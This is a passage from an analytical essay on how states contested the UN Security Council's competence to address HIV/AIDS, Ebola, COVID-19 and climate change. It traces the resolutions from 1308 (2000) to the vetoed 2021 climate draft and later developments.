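Vice-President Al Gore, who chaired the meeting, asked the Council to adopt "a new, more expansive definition" of security. His agenda for it included the environment, drugs, corruption, terrorism and new pandemics. Governments that feared encroachment could reasonably conclude that AIDS was only the first of these issues the Council would take up.

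The clearest objection came from Namibia, one of the countries the debate was meant to help. Its health minister, Libertine Amathila, said that HIV/AIDS was not under the Council's purview. She wanted the Council to help through its ordinary work, by ending Africa's wars so that governments could put the money spent on them into health. She also urged arms producers to stop supplying rebel movements.

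Other speakers differed on how far the Council's role should extend. Nigeria's ambassador wanted AIDS treated as a security issue within the Council's competence. Brazil's ambassador, Gelson Fonseca, promised that the debate would not lead the Council to take over other organs' tasks. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, considered the subject legitimate but suggested that the Council focus on soldiers, since moving armies spread the virus. The Council did roughly that six months later.

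### How resolution 1308 became a text about peacekeepers

On 17 July 2000 the Council adopted resolution 1308, its first on a health issue. In the preamble, the Council addressed the epidemic as a whole and warned that AIDS, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" (United Nations, 2000). Its requests were much narrower, and nearly all concerned peacekeepers and other personnel on UN missions. It asked the Secretary-General to improve their training and encouraged interested states to consider voluntary, confidential testing and counselling for troops they were about to send.

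In the preamble, the Council also emphasises "the important roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council", the two bodies whose work objectors thought it was encroaching on. It recalls a special ECOSOC meeting on AIDS and welcomes the Assembly's decision to take up the subject.

Even Britain, the sponsors' closest ally, had doubts about the Council's competence. *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, a conference paper by Rushton (2009), quotes British Foreign Office telegrams that he obtained under freedom of information law. Four days before the vote, London told its mission in New York that the draft did "not obviously fall within the Security Council's competence", but instructed it to keep supporting the United States "by shortening and amending the text". In public, Britain's ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, argued that the Council must focus on AIDS, though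 he added that it did not have the primary responsibility for tackling it. Gordanić counts France as well as China and Russia among the initial opponents.

Rushton also found that the sponsors made a late change to the draft's last paragraph. On 15 July it still said that the Council "Decides to remain actively seized of the matter", the usual formula for keeping a subject under consideration. Two days later the sponsors had replaced this with text expressing keen interest in further discussion among UN bodies, states and industry about access to treatment. Objectors could welcome the change, since the Council gave up an explicit claim to the subject and left the next step to others.

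Namibia, Tunisia, Mali, Zimbabwe and Malawi all spoke in July about the price of medicines or poor countries' lack of access to them, and the Council could do very little about drug prices. Limiting the resolution to matters within the Council's competence made it easier to defend legally, but it left out what many African speakers most wanted. Those who argue that the subject was outside the Council's competence can say that this is why it belonged in bodies that deal with trade and development.

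The focus on peacekeepers also created new opponents. Indonesia's delegate asked in July whether AIDS and peacekeeping were really related. Only four states from outside the Council spoke that day, which the British mission thought might reflect opposition among the countries that supply troops. According to the United Nations, India's ambassador, Kamalesh Sharma, told the Council in January 2001 that no country had gone to war because of AIDS. He resented the suggestion that peacekeepers were likely carriers, and said that no Indian peacekeeper had arrived in Africa with HIV or left with it. At the same meeting, Costa Rica's ambassador challenged the Council's competence more directly, calling its authority to deal with AIDS "greatly restricted". He wanted the Assembly to address the issue more squarely.

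For the troop contributors, the resolution mainly raised a question of sovereignty because it concerned their own soldiers. Holbrooke had wanted the UN to insist on HIV testing. He told The Village Voice that the strongest resistance came from African governments, which were worried about stigma and privacy. The Council settled for encouraging governments to test their soldiers, without requiring it.

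### What the narrower resolution achieved

The fear that the Council would displace other bodies proved unfounded in this case. In June 2001 the General Assembly held a special session on AIDS and adopted a Declaration of Commitment. Rushton traces the Global Fund, which became a major source of money for AIDS programmes, to pledges at that session and not to the Council. He also notes that little of the Assembly's discussion was about security. The Council's attention may have helped raise the profile of AIDS, but all the UN's members still debated and set the general policy.

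The Council had a measurable effect on peacekeeping after a slow start. In January 2001 Holbrooke complained that the peacekeeping department had only just begun to act and was handing out leaflets written five years earlier. By the time Rushton wrote, most large missions had full-time AIDS advisers. Peacekeepers received training before and during deployment, and missions had to offer them free, voluntary counselling and testing. Resolutions that set up or renewed missions commonly mentioned HIV/AIDS.

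The Council returned to the subject in 2003 and 2005 and then let it lapse. A 2005 report for the UN's AIDS programme by Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins may have contributed. They found that writers on AIDS and armies had repeated high infection rates from one secondary source to another. The Council's competence to discuss AIDS depended on the disease's link to security, and the evidence for part of that link was weak. Malawi's delegate had unintentionally pointed to another weakness in July 2000, when he observed that Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe were among the worst-hit countries and had been largely stable for a decade.

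### Resolution 1983 and the reversed argument

Gabon brought AIDS back to the Council in June 2011, on the eve of an Assembly meeting on the same subject. The Council's 2000 resolution had dealt with the health of peacekeepers. The new one, resolution 1983, also encouraged missions to include HIV prevention, treatment and care in their work with local people, for example when they helped to disarm fighters or rebuild security forces. It linked the epidemic to sexual violence in war and asked states to support health services for women with HIV during and after conflicts.

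The security claim became weaker at the same time. Resolution 1983 does not repeat the warning that AIDS, if unchecked, may pose a risk to security. It focuses instead on how war makes AIDS worse through displacement, rape and the loss of medical care. This is a safer legal basis, because a Council member no longer has to show that the virus causes wars, only that wars already on the Council's agenda spread it.

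Governments that had doubted the Council's role could accept this version. At the UN Security Council's *6547th meeting* (2011), Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that HIV/AIDS "is not a source of conflicts", although conflicts help it to spread. He asked for tasks to be divided properly among the Assembly, the Council and ECOSOC, and saw the Council's added value in conflict and post-conflict situations. Hardeep Singh Puri, speaking for India, said that the heaviest burden fell on societies that had nothing to do with conflict, and that the instability feared in 2000 had not appeared. China had not spoken in either AIDS debate in 2000, but its ambassador now credited the Council with raising the profile of HIV/AIDS. All three countries voted in favour.

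Supporters conceded some of the same points. Brazil's ambassador noted that predictions of collapsing states had not come true. Susan Rice of the United States said peacekeepers had not become the carriers people had feared, and gave much of the credit to better policies in national armies. If she was right, the 2000 resolution may have been useful even though some of the reasoning behind it was mistaken.

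The wording of such resolutions matters partly because summaries exaggerate it. The UN press release *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention, Treatment* (2011) opens by describing an earlier commitment to address the pandemic "as a threat to international peace and security". The Council had not used that phrase in resolution 1308, though officials and scholars have often described the resolution that way. This helps to explain why objectors bargain so hard over a few words in a preamble.

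### Ebola and the states that asked for help

On 18 September 2014, in resolution 2177, the Council determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was "a threat to international peace and security". The outbreak had by then killed about 2,600 people, most of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. None of the three was at war, and Liberia and Sierra Leone had been at peace for about a decade. The American Society of International Law's *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* notes that this was the first time the Council had treated a disease outbreak itself, rather than its effect on a conflict, as such a threat.

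The Council's Ebola resolution, the boldest of its health texts, had 134 co-sponsors, more than any earlier Council resolution, according to Scrip's *Ebola*, a trade news report. Co-sponsors from outside the Council could not vote, but over two thirds of the UN's members had backed the text. The objection that fifteen unrepresentative states were imposing it on the rest therefore had little force.

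The sovereignty objection was weak, mainly because the three countries wanted the Council involved and their presidents had asked for international help. They also had more to fear from neglect than from Council involvement, because neighbouring states had closed their borders and airlines had stopped flying to them.

The WHO supported the resolution too, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, briefed the Council. In August she had declared the outbreak an international health emergency under the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on the spread of disease. The Council is harder to accuse of encroaching on a specialized agency when the head of that agency asks for its support. Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security* argues that the Council stepped in because the Regulations had failed to produce an early and adequate response.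 If so, the case is a precedent for the Council acting after the responsible body has proved unable to cope, which is narrower than a general authority over health.

The Council also avoided Chapter VII. Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014), a legal comment published on the day of the vote, attributes this to Russian concerns and places the resolution under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Völkerrechtsblog reads the finding as one under Article 39. Both readings are possible because the Council named neither chapter. It used the verb "determine" from Article 39 but took none of the measures Article 39 allows. Russia's caution therefore protected states against sanctions or compulsory measures in 2014, but the finding can still be cited as a precedent.

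The most intrusive part of the text concerned other countries. According to the American Society of International Law, the Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries. Control over borders is central to sovereignty, and the governments that had closed theirs had not asked the Council for anything. Liberia's consent could not replace that of a neighbour afraid of infection. The Council therefore used the phrase "calls on", which left each government free to decide. If it had used Chapter VII to order states to open their borders, the sovereignty objection would have been much stronger, and the long list of co-sponsors would probably have been shorter.

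The consent of the three governments did not settle whether the Council had competence to act, because governments cannot give it a power that the Charter withholds. The legal case still rested on the danger to peace. The Council argued that the Ebola outbreak could undo recovery from civil war and lead to unrest, which was plausible in Liberia and Sierra Leone but less so as a general claim about epidemics.

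The UN's practical response to Ebola did not depend on the Council alone. The Secretary-General created a UN mission to direct the work, and the General Assembly endorsed his plan in resolution 69/1, a day after the Council's vote. The Global Observatory describes the mission as neither a peacekeeping nor a political one, led jointly by the UN Secretariat and the WHO. This division of labour largely met the encroachment objection, because the Council drew attention to the emergency while all 193 members had a say in the operation and the WHO helped to run it.

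Some lawyers were still uneasy. The Global Observatory quotes two WHO legal advisers, Gian Luca Burci and Jakob Quirin, who wrote that the two resolutions together were arguably the culmination of a trend towards "securitization" of global health. The term means treating a problem as a security threat to justify exceptional attention or measures. Rushton had earlier called for vigilance about how such thinking affects the response to disease. The risk is that governments will pay for outbreaks that frighten them and neglect ordinary illnesses that kill more people. This criticism of policy applies even if the Council acted within its powers.

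In October 2018 the Council adopted resolution 2439 on another Ebola outbreak, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This case was easier to justify because armed groups were attacking health workers in a region where the UN already had a large peacekeeping force. The Council condemned the attacks and demanded safe access for the people fighting the disease, and it did not need to call the outbreak itself a threat to peace. It was hard to argue that protecting medical teams from militias was a matter for ECOSOC.

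### COVID-19 and the hundred days

The WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. On 23 March the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a global ceasefire so that the world could deal with the disease. The Council backed his appeal in resolution 2532 on 1 July, a hundred days later.

China, Russia and South Africa initially argued that the COVID-19 pandemic was a health matter and so outside the Council's work. China held the presidency in March 2020 and arranged no meeting on the pandemic. It also had a motive unrelated to the Charter, since the first known cases were in Wuhan and the United States wanted any text to mention the virus's origin. The objectors were too few to prevent a meeting once most elected members wanted one, and the Council met privately by video on 9 April.

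By then the Assembly had already acted. On 2 April it adopted resolution 74/270, which called for cooperation against the pandemic and recommended following the WHO's guidelines. On 20 April it adopted resolution 74/274 on access to medicines, vaccines and equipment. Because delegates could not gather in person, the Assembly used a silence procedure, under which a draft passed only if none of the 193 members objected. The Assembly still reached agreement faster than the Council, which counts against the argument that states accept a small Council in exchange for speed. However, the Assembly could only make recommendations, and a demand that armies and rebels stop fighting carries more weight when it comes from the Council.

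After 9 April the main obstacle was a dispute over the WHO rather than the Council's competence. China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO. The United States, which accused the WHO of favouring China and suspended funding for it in April, refused. France and Tunisia, the drafters, proposed an indirect reference to the UN's specialized health agencies, but the United States rejected that too on 8 May. Members also had to decide whether a ceasefire should cover operations against terrorist groups, and eventually exempted such operations. The sponsors left the WHO out and referred instead to General Assembly resolution 74/270, which mentions it.

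Of the hundred days, the legal objection to the Council's competence can account for at most the 17 before the first meeting. Another 29 days went on drafting, when China and the United States were already quarrelling over the WHO, and the remaining 54 followed the American refusal of 8 May. On this rough division, the dispute between the two countries delayed the Council by about two months, and possibly longer.

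The dispute also cost the sponsors the usual clause acknowledging the responsible agency. They could not name the WHO without losing a permanent member.

The final text was cautious about the Charter. The Council described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase from Chapter VI, and demanded a ceasefire in conflicts already on its agenda. A pandemic that had killed half a million people received a milder label than an outbreak that had killed 2,600. This comparison supports the argument, made in a reflection published by the European Society of International Law, that the securitization of health is not a linear process. The resolution asked fighters to pause for at least ninety days, and when that period ended UN officials were pleading with the Council to renew its call.

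In February 2021 the Council adopted resolution 2565, which sought pauses in fighting so that health workers could vaccinate people in war zones, and called for fairer access to vaccines in countries affected by conflict. The request for pauses resembles the Council's demand for safe access in the Congo. The call for fairer access comes closer to the WHO's work and to trade policy, so the objection about competence is stronger there, although the Council again imposed no duty on states to share vaccines.

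### When the objection lost force

| Resolution | How the Council described the danger | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000), HIV/AIDS | May pose a risk to stability and security | Training and voluntary testing of peacekeepers |
| 1983 (2011), HIV/AIDS | Conflict can worsen the epidemic | HIV prevention and care in the work of UN missions |
| 2177 (2014), Ebola in West Africa | A threat to international peace and security | Aid, and an end to general travel restrictions |
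| 2439 (2018), Ebola in the Congo | Insecurity hampers the response | Safe access for health workers |
| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | Likely to endanger peace and security | A ceasefire in conflicts on the Council's agenda |
| 2565 (2021), COVID-19 | Likely to endanger peace and security | Pauses in fighting for vaccination, and fairer access to vaccines |

The Council's resolutions on HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19 never imposed a general duty on states to change their health laws, which is probably the main reason they could pass unanimously. A government that doubted the Council's competence could vote in favour without giving up any control at home. States had reacted differently in 2004 to Resolution 1540, which required them to legislate. The health cases are therefore weak evidence that states would accept binding Council rules on disease.

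A link to conflicts or peacekeeping missions also weakened the objection, and it explains most of the six texts. Consent mattered most in West Africa in 2014, where that link was weakest. Consent could not have played the same role in 2020, because the virus had spread worldwide and no small group of affected states could invite the Council to act on behalf of the others. A request for help is persuasive when a danger is concentrated in a few places, but when the danger is global, some of the states that want the Council to act would also have to change their own behaviour.

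Support from the responsible agency also helped in 2014, but sponsors may find it harder to use now. In January 2025 the United States, which has a veto, gave notice that it would leave the WHO. Sponsors who offer to affirm the WHO's leading role to reassure states worried about encroachment can expect US resistance.

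## Climate change: from the 2007 protest letters to the 2021 veto

Climate change differs from disease because some states caused far more of it than others. Governments also had a treaty on it before the Security Council first discussed the subject. In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, the countries that had grown rich by burning coal and oil accepted heavier duties than the rest. Developing countries therefore risked losing this arrangement if the Council took over, and they have used the encroachment objection more fully here than on any other subject.

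### The letters of April 2007

Britain held the Council presidency in April 2007 and proposed an open debate on energy, security and climate. According to a news agency report, *Security Council Accused of Overstepping Bounds* (Deen, 2007), the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, told journalists that he planned neither a presidential statement nor a resolution, and that holding the meeting was important in itself.

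Cuba protested first, on behalf of the NAM. Núñez Mordoche (2007), in *Letter dated 12 April 2007 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, repeated the movement's usual complaint about encroachment. She added that the climate convention was the appropriate forum for considering the risks of climate change as well as the response to them, which would leave the Council with nothing to discuss.

Pakistan, which chaired the G77, followed four days later. In the Group of 77's *Letter dated 16 April 2007 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan* (2007), Munir Akram argued that the Charter assigns economic and social development to the General Assembly and ECOSOC. He wrote that the Council's encroachment infringed on their authority and compromised the rights of the UN's general membership, combining the competence and representation claims. A binding treaty and the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits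 on emissions, already covered climate change, and Akram wrote that "No role was envisaged for the Security Council." He also urged developed countries to meet their Kyoto commitments and hoped that the debate would not set a precedent.

Akram's claim that the Council has no role is weaker than it sounds. He told Deen that a 2002 summit in Johannesburg had assigned the work on sustainable development to the Assembly, ECOSOC, the convention and several other bodies. But assigning development policy to those bodies does not bar the Council from discussing a conflict over water. Akram also accepted that whether such subjects threaten the peace is a matter of interpretation.

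The objectors may have had enough votes to stop the meeting. Deen counted eight Council members in the G77: China, Congo, Ghana, Indonesia, Panama, Peru, Qatar and South Africa. Seven would have been enough to defeat the agenda, but the Council adopted it without a vote. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5663rd meeting* (2007), four of the eight then welcomed the debate. Congo's ambassador, Basile Ikouebe, shared the two groups' concerns about the proper domain of each UN body but thought the danger mattered more. He wanted the Council to sound an alarm and other bodies to write the rules. Panama cited the Council's 2000 debate on AIDS as a useful example.

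### Britain's defence and the objectors' answers

Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, chaired the debate on 17 April, in which more than fifty delegations spoke. She argued that the Council could take up climate change because it had a duty to prevent conflict, and an unstable climate would increase migration and competition for resources. She denied that Britain wanted to pre-empt the Assembly, ECOSOC or the convention. She said she had led Britain's negotiators in the convention for five years and was the last person who would want to undermine it. France's ambassador agreed that the Council was not the main forum for the subject, but he called "institutional squabbling" inappropriate given the stakes.

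Beckett answered the charge that Britain was trying to move the climate negotiations to the Council. Her argument about conflict prevention was less complete because it did not address the objection, based on Article 55, that a link between drought and war does not by itself make drought a matter for the Council.

Britain's promise that the meeting would have no outcome mattered greatly to the objectors. Dumisani Kumalo of South Africa said so directly and hoped that climate change would not become an item on the Council's agenda. China wanted the meeting to be an exception, with no documents or follow-up. Indonesia accepted the aim of raising awareness but did not want to set a precedent. These governments got most of what they asked for without a vote, but they could not stop later Council presidents from holding more debates.

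Nirupam Sen of India made the most careful legal objection, recorded in the second part of the UN Security Council record. He said that climate change was not a threat under Article 39 of the Charter, and that nobody could contemplate using sanctions under Article 41 against it. Treating "an uncertain long-term prospect" as a security threat would amend the Charter informally, although Articles 108 and 109 set out how states must amend it. Sen's argument is strong against enforcement but much weaker against a debate, since Article 34 sets a lower threshold for looking into a situation.

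Kumalo argued that the effects he had described did not "as yet" directly threaten peace. This objection, like Sen's, depends partly on timing, so it weakens if the effects become more severe. The claim that the Charter gives economic and social subjects to other bodies does not depend on how severe the effects are.

Qatar objected that the Council was not the best body for the subject because its "power hierarchy" was too unbalanced. It proposed that the Council and ECOSOC meet jointly and send the result to the Assembly, a procedure that would have answered much of the objection that the Council was unrepresentative. Cuba, speaking for 118 Non-Aligned Movement states, complained that delegations that had asked for the floor later were allowed to speak before it.

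### The small island states

The strongest support for the debate came from countries that belong to the same groups as the objectors. Robert Aisi, Papua New Guinea's ambassador, spoke for eleven Pacific island states. He said the dangers they faced were no less serious than those facing peoples threatened by guns and bombs, and that a half-metre rise in sea level would put the survival of their populations at risk. He wanted the Council to keep the subject under continuous review and to examine what happens to a state's sovereignty and legal rights when it loses its land, but he did not expect it to join the negotiations under the convention.

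Aisi's request reverses the usual sovereignty claim. Other governments feared that the Council would interfere in their affairs, but the Pacific states feared having no territory left to govern. A promise that the Council will stay out of their internal affairs would do little to address that fear. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands also raised the future of the large sea areas where they control fishing.

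The islands' case is hard to fit into the cautious reading of "threat to the peace", which requires some link to violence. Tuvalu's representative told the Council that his country had no army and would pose no security threat even if it suffered the full consequences of climate change. He therefore asked the Council to treat environmental decline as a security issue in itself, even where armed conflict is unlikely. The Council could accept this only under the widest reading of its mandate, which counts the loss of a country as a threat to peace even if it causes no violence.

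Sen drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He called the danger to the islands' existence far more important than an uncertain threat to international security, and said that they therefore needed money and technology to adapt. The Council can provide neither, but the islands had spent years asking for both in other forums. The Solomon Islands' ambassador complained that governments discussed climate change "like a comet", in substance only every four or five years, and that no UN organ worked on it all year round. He also cited a tsunami, which weakened his case because climate change does not cause tsunamis.

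The islands did not see themselves as opponents of the G77. The Maldives endorsed the group's position on sustainable development while thanking Britain for the debate, and called cooperation among the UN's main organs "indispensable". Cuba's letter had used almost the same words to support a demand that the Council respect the other bodies, whereas the Maldives used them to support having all the bodies work on climate change. Singapore told the objectors that it was pointless to complain about encroachment if the Assembly did not meet the challenge itself.

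### Why the forum affects who pays

The claim specific to climate change concerns the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under Article 3 of the UN climate convention, all states should protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead. The convention lists those countries in an annex, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for them alone. Most industrial greenhouse gas emissions up to then had come from countries that were already rich, so the reasoning is that these countries should cut emissions first and help others pay for cleaner energy and for protection against the effects of climate change.

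Objectors feared that the Council would overlook this division. Egypt's delegate said that developing countries saw the debate as an attempt by developed ones to "shrug off" their responsibilities, and he accused some countries of promoting "shared responsibilities" in place of differentiated ones. Venezuela made the same charge and argued that each state has the sovereign right to decide alone how to use its energy resources.

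Other governments' statements that day gave the fear some basis. Japan's ambassador said developing countries already produced 40 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions and wanted every significant emitter to join the next agreement. Australia wanted all the major economies to act. Both positions were reasonable, since a treaty that leaves out fast-growing emitters cannot stabilise the climate. But these governments were arguing for more countries to share the duties in the Security Council, the body where developing countries had the least influence.

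A binding Council resolution on emissions could weaken the climate convention's division of duties between rich and poor states. It would prevail over the convention under Article 103 of the UN Charter, and it could impose the same duties on both groups, as resolutions 1373 and 1540 did. This risk is remote, because no sponsor has proposed such a resolution and the largest emitters include permanent members that could veto it.

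The more realistic danger is that the convention's duties remain intact but political attention moves away from the countries that owe them. Most of the wars on the Council's agenda are in countries that emit very little. When its members discuss climate change, they are therefore likely to talk much more about herders and farmers around Lake Chad than about power stations in Europe or the United States. Their recommendations will then tend to concern how poor governments manage water and migration.

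A security debate can also put more pressure on rich countries. Beckett quoted President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who had called climate change an act of aggression by the rich against the poor. Tuvalu spoke of a war fought with "chimney stacks and exhaust pipes". Papua New Guinea wanted the Council to ensure that each country's efforts matched its resources, which is close to the principle the G77 was defending. The islands hoped the Council would hold large emitters to account. The G77 had good reason to doubt that it would, because several large emitters have permanent seats.

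### What the objection did to the texts

After the debate the Pacific states took the subject to the General Assembly, where the objectors had said it belonged. On 3 June 2009 the Assembly adopted resolution 63/281 without a vote. The resolution invited the relevant UN organs to intensify their work on climate change, including its possible security implications, "as appropriate and within their respective mandates". It recognised that the Assembly and ECOSOC are responsible for sustainable development, including climate change, and called the UN climate convention the key instrument for dealing with it.

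Both sides could use this wording. A defender of the Council can say that all 192 member states at the time invited every relevant organ to act, while an objector can reply that the Assembly left the meaning of "respective mandates" open. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report. He issued it later that year, and it described climate change as a threat multiplier, a factor that makes existing dangers worse. The resolution was a considerable success for the islands because the Assembly, the body with the best claim to represent everyone, had recognized the security problem.

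Germany brought climate change back to the Council in July 2011 and sought a presidential statement. Russia and China were reluctant, and the American ambassador, Susan Rice, rebuked the members holding up agreement. The Council agreed a text on 20 July, the day of the debate, but the sponsors had made concessions in almost every sentence. The statement recognised the responsibility of the Assembly and ECOSOC for climate change, repeated the Assembly's words about the convention, and quoted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

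The Council heavily qualified its warning. It expressed concern that "possible" adverse effects of climate change "may, in the long run," aggravate "certain existing threats" to peace. Nineteen years earlier, in 1992, its members had named ecological instability among the threats to peace and security without any such qualification, but after two debates on climate change they could agree only on weaker wording.

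The sponsors did obtain one practical request from the Council, which asked the Secretary-General to include in his reports information on the possible security implications of climate change when these drive a conflict, hinder a mission or endanger the consolidation of peace. The request covered only matters already before the Council. The objectors had kept climate change from becoming a separate subject of the Council's work but had accepted that it could be part of a conflict.

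The Council applied this compromise most clearly in resolution 2349 of 31 March 2017, on the Lake Chad region, where the armed group Boko Haram was fighting the governments of Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria. The Council, which was already dealing with the war, unanimously recognised that climate change and ecological changes, "among other factors", had harmed the region's stability through drought, water scarcity and food insecurity. It called for governments and the UN to assess and manage these risks, but did not require any state to cut emissions. In 2018 the Council put similar wording into resolutions on Somalia and Mali.

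This regional wording answers the competence claim well, but critics of blame-shifting had feared this kind of text. The Council asked the four governments around Lake Chad, which had contributed very little to global warming, to manage its effects, and the resolution contains no matching request to large emitters.

Germany prepared a thematic resolution for its presidency in July 2020 but did not put it to a vote, because this time the United States was ready to veto it. The Trump administration rejected climate policy in general. It was not defending the convention's division of duties, since it was then withdrawing from the 2015 Paris Agreement, which governments had negotiated under the convention. Instead of a resolution, Germany and its partners set up an Informal Expert Group on Climate and Security, in which Council members discuss particular countries with UN officials.

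### The draft of December 2021

Ireland and Niger tried again with a new draft resolution after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as US president. *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary published by the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes their draft as focused more narrowly than Germany's on operations and actions that the Council had mandated. It calls the draft's main purpose symbolic, because adoption would have put climate change firmly on the agenda, as resolution 1325 had done for women, peace and security.

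The draft asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected security in countries and regions on the Council's agenda, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). The Russian ambassador quoted a passage that would have made climate-related risks "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. The draft also called climate change "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability", according to What's In Blue's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). The sponsors had dropped much of the caution of the 2011 statement.

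On 13 December 2021 twelve members voted for the draft resolution, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021). Russia's vote was a veto, while India's had no effect on the result. The United Nations' *Draft resolution* lists 113 states as sponsors, well over half of the UN's members.

The United Nations' list includes Qatar and Sudan, although in 2007 Qatar doubted that the Council was suitable and Sudan delivered the African Group's objection to the debate. The list does not include Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan or South Africa.

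Thirteen of the fifteen members spoke at the meeting. France and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines voted in favour without explaining their votes. The table leaves out these two and the two sponsors, and lists the main reasons of the other eleven members.

| Member | Vote | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | The draft assumes an automatic link between climate and conflict, hides the real causes of wars, and could become a pretext to put almost any country on the agenda |
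| India | Against | Decisions would move from a body that works by consensus to one without most developing countries, and rich states would escape their promises |
| China | Abstained | The link is unclear, and the draft leaves out differentiated responsibilities and help for poor countries |
| Kenya | In favour | Climate change threatens peace, but the sponsors should have sought consensus and the Council should also deal with the major emitters |
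| Viet Nam | In favour | The convention is the primary forum, but this does not exclude the Council |
| United States | In favour | Council action would reinforce the Paris Agreement and the convention |
| United Kingdom | In favour | Climate change directly affects peace, and the Council needs more frequent reports |
| Norway | In favour | The aim is to prevent conflict, not to take over other bodies' tasks |
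| Mexico | In favour | The draft recognises the central place of the convention |
| Tunisia | In favour | The Council needs an evolving approach, alongside other UN bodies |
| Estonia | In favour | The Council should answer vulnerable states, especially in the Pacific |

Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, had replied to the competence claim before the vote. She said the draft dealt with climate-related risks in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, "no more, no less". Abdou Abarry of Niger, who held the presidency, asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when the World Health Organization existed, if the existence of another forum excluded the Council. This is a good reply to those who voted for the COVID-19 resolutions, as Russia, India and China did in 2020–21. It is less effective against a government that considers a ceasefire during a pandemic a much more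 ordinary task for the Council than a general policy on climate.

Byrne Nason also at least partly answered Russia's warning about pretexts, because a text confined to conflicts already on the agenda gives the Council no new countries to discuss. But Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, could point to the broader language about global peace. He also made a fair practical criticism when he doubted that peacekeepers could assess the effects of climate change after brief training.

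Byrne Nason called the evidence for a link between climate change and conflict compelling, but she also said that governments needed to understand the link better. Both can be true, since research can establish that drought contributes to violence without showing how much it contributes in a particular place. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to know more about the effect in particular places before the Council drew general conclusions. The report that the draft requested would have helped to provide that information.

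The sponsors said almost nothing about who should pay. India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, demanded a trillion dollars in climate finance and accused the supporters of trying to obscure their failure to deliver under the convention. Kenya's Martin Kimani voted for the draft but shared much of this suspicion. He said that at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier, some of the draft's strongest supporters had helped to reverse previous commitments, and he asked what they hoped to achieve in the Council that they could not have achieved in Glasgow. No supporter answered him directly. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that Council action would reinforce the convention, but she did not say how it would raise money for poor countries.

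China's argument about climate finance went further than its legal position allowed. Zhang suggested that the Council use its "unique authority" to set up a mechanism to monitor whether developed countries kept their climate promises, with a special envoy for climate finance. He may have meant this mainly as a taunt, but supervising climate finance would give the Council a much larger role in climate policy than Ireland and Niger had proposed. China seems to have objected as much to which countries would bear the duties as to the choice of the Council as the forum.

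Both sides claimed to speak for the wider membership. Byrne Nason cited the 113 sponsors, while Nebenzia replied that eighty countries had not supported the text and said the veto protected them. His count is misleading because a state can support a draft without sponsoring it, as France, Kenya and Viet Nam did when they voted in favour. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reports that France did not sponsor the draft because it feared that a Russian veto would set back the subject. But the sponsors' majority does not fully answer the representation claim either, since most sponsors had no vote on this text and would have had none on a stronger one later.

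China, India and Russia proposed an alternative resolution on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, that mentioned climate change among several problems, including terrorism and poverty. Tirumurti accepted that climate change might have worsened conflicts there. According to Crisis Group, neither Ireland nor Niger saw the proposal as a real substitute, and talks on it were half-hearted. Still, the offer shows that the legal disagreement had narrowed. Both sides now accepted that the Council could consider climate change in a particular conflict, but they disagreed about whether it should adopt a general text that diplomats could cite in every later negotiation.

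### Country mandates and joint pledges after the veto

Byrne Nason said immediately after the veto that the Council could build on its texts about particular countries and regions, and Zhang recommended the same approach. In the following years, the Council continued to refer to climate change in some mandates, and its presidents continued to hold debates on it, including one on rising sea levels in February 2023. Since the veto, no sponsor has brought another general climate resolution to a vote.

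From 2023, groups of Council members also made joint pledges on climate, peace and security, promising to raise the subject during their presidencies and in negotiations on mandates. The pledges bind only the governments that make them, so objectors cannot veto them. They are also the weakest kind of result, because each promise lapses when the member leaves the Council unless its successor takes it up.

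The Council can address climate change through country mandates only while it has missions in those countries. In 2018 it extended its Lake Chad wording on climate to Mali and Somalia. The UN closed its mission in Mali in 2023 at the request of Mali's government, and the Council set October 2026 as the end date for its political mission in Somalia.

A bigger change came from the United States, which in 2021 had sponsored the draft and called the climate crisis a security crisis. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, it gave notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement again, and that year it had references to climate change removed from many Council texts. If adopted, the 2021 thematic resolution would have given other members agreed wording to cite in these negotiations, but it could not have obliged the United States to accept that wording in a new mandate. In November 2025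 Sierra Leone still held a debate on climate-related risks and the damage that war does to the environment, a subject Nebenzia had accused Western states of neglecting.

Meanwhile, the Pacific states had returned to the Assembly. In March 2023, led by Vanuatu, they and their allies persuaded it to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court held in its advisory opinion of July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, that breaching these duties can create an obligation to repair the harm, and that differentiated responsibilities should guide how states interpret the climate treaties. The opinion is not binding, but it went further on the responsibility of emitters than anything the sponsors had asked of the Council in 2021.

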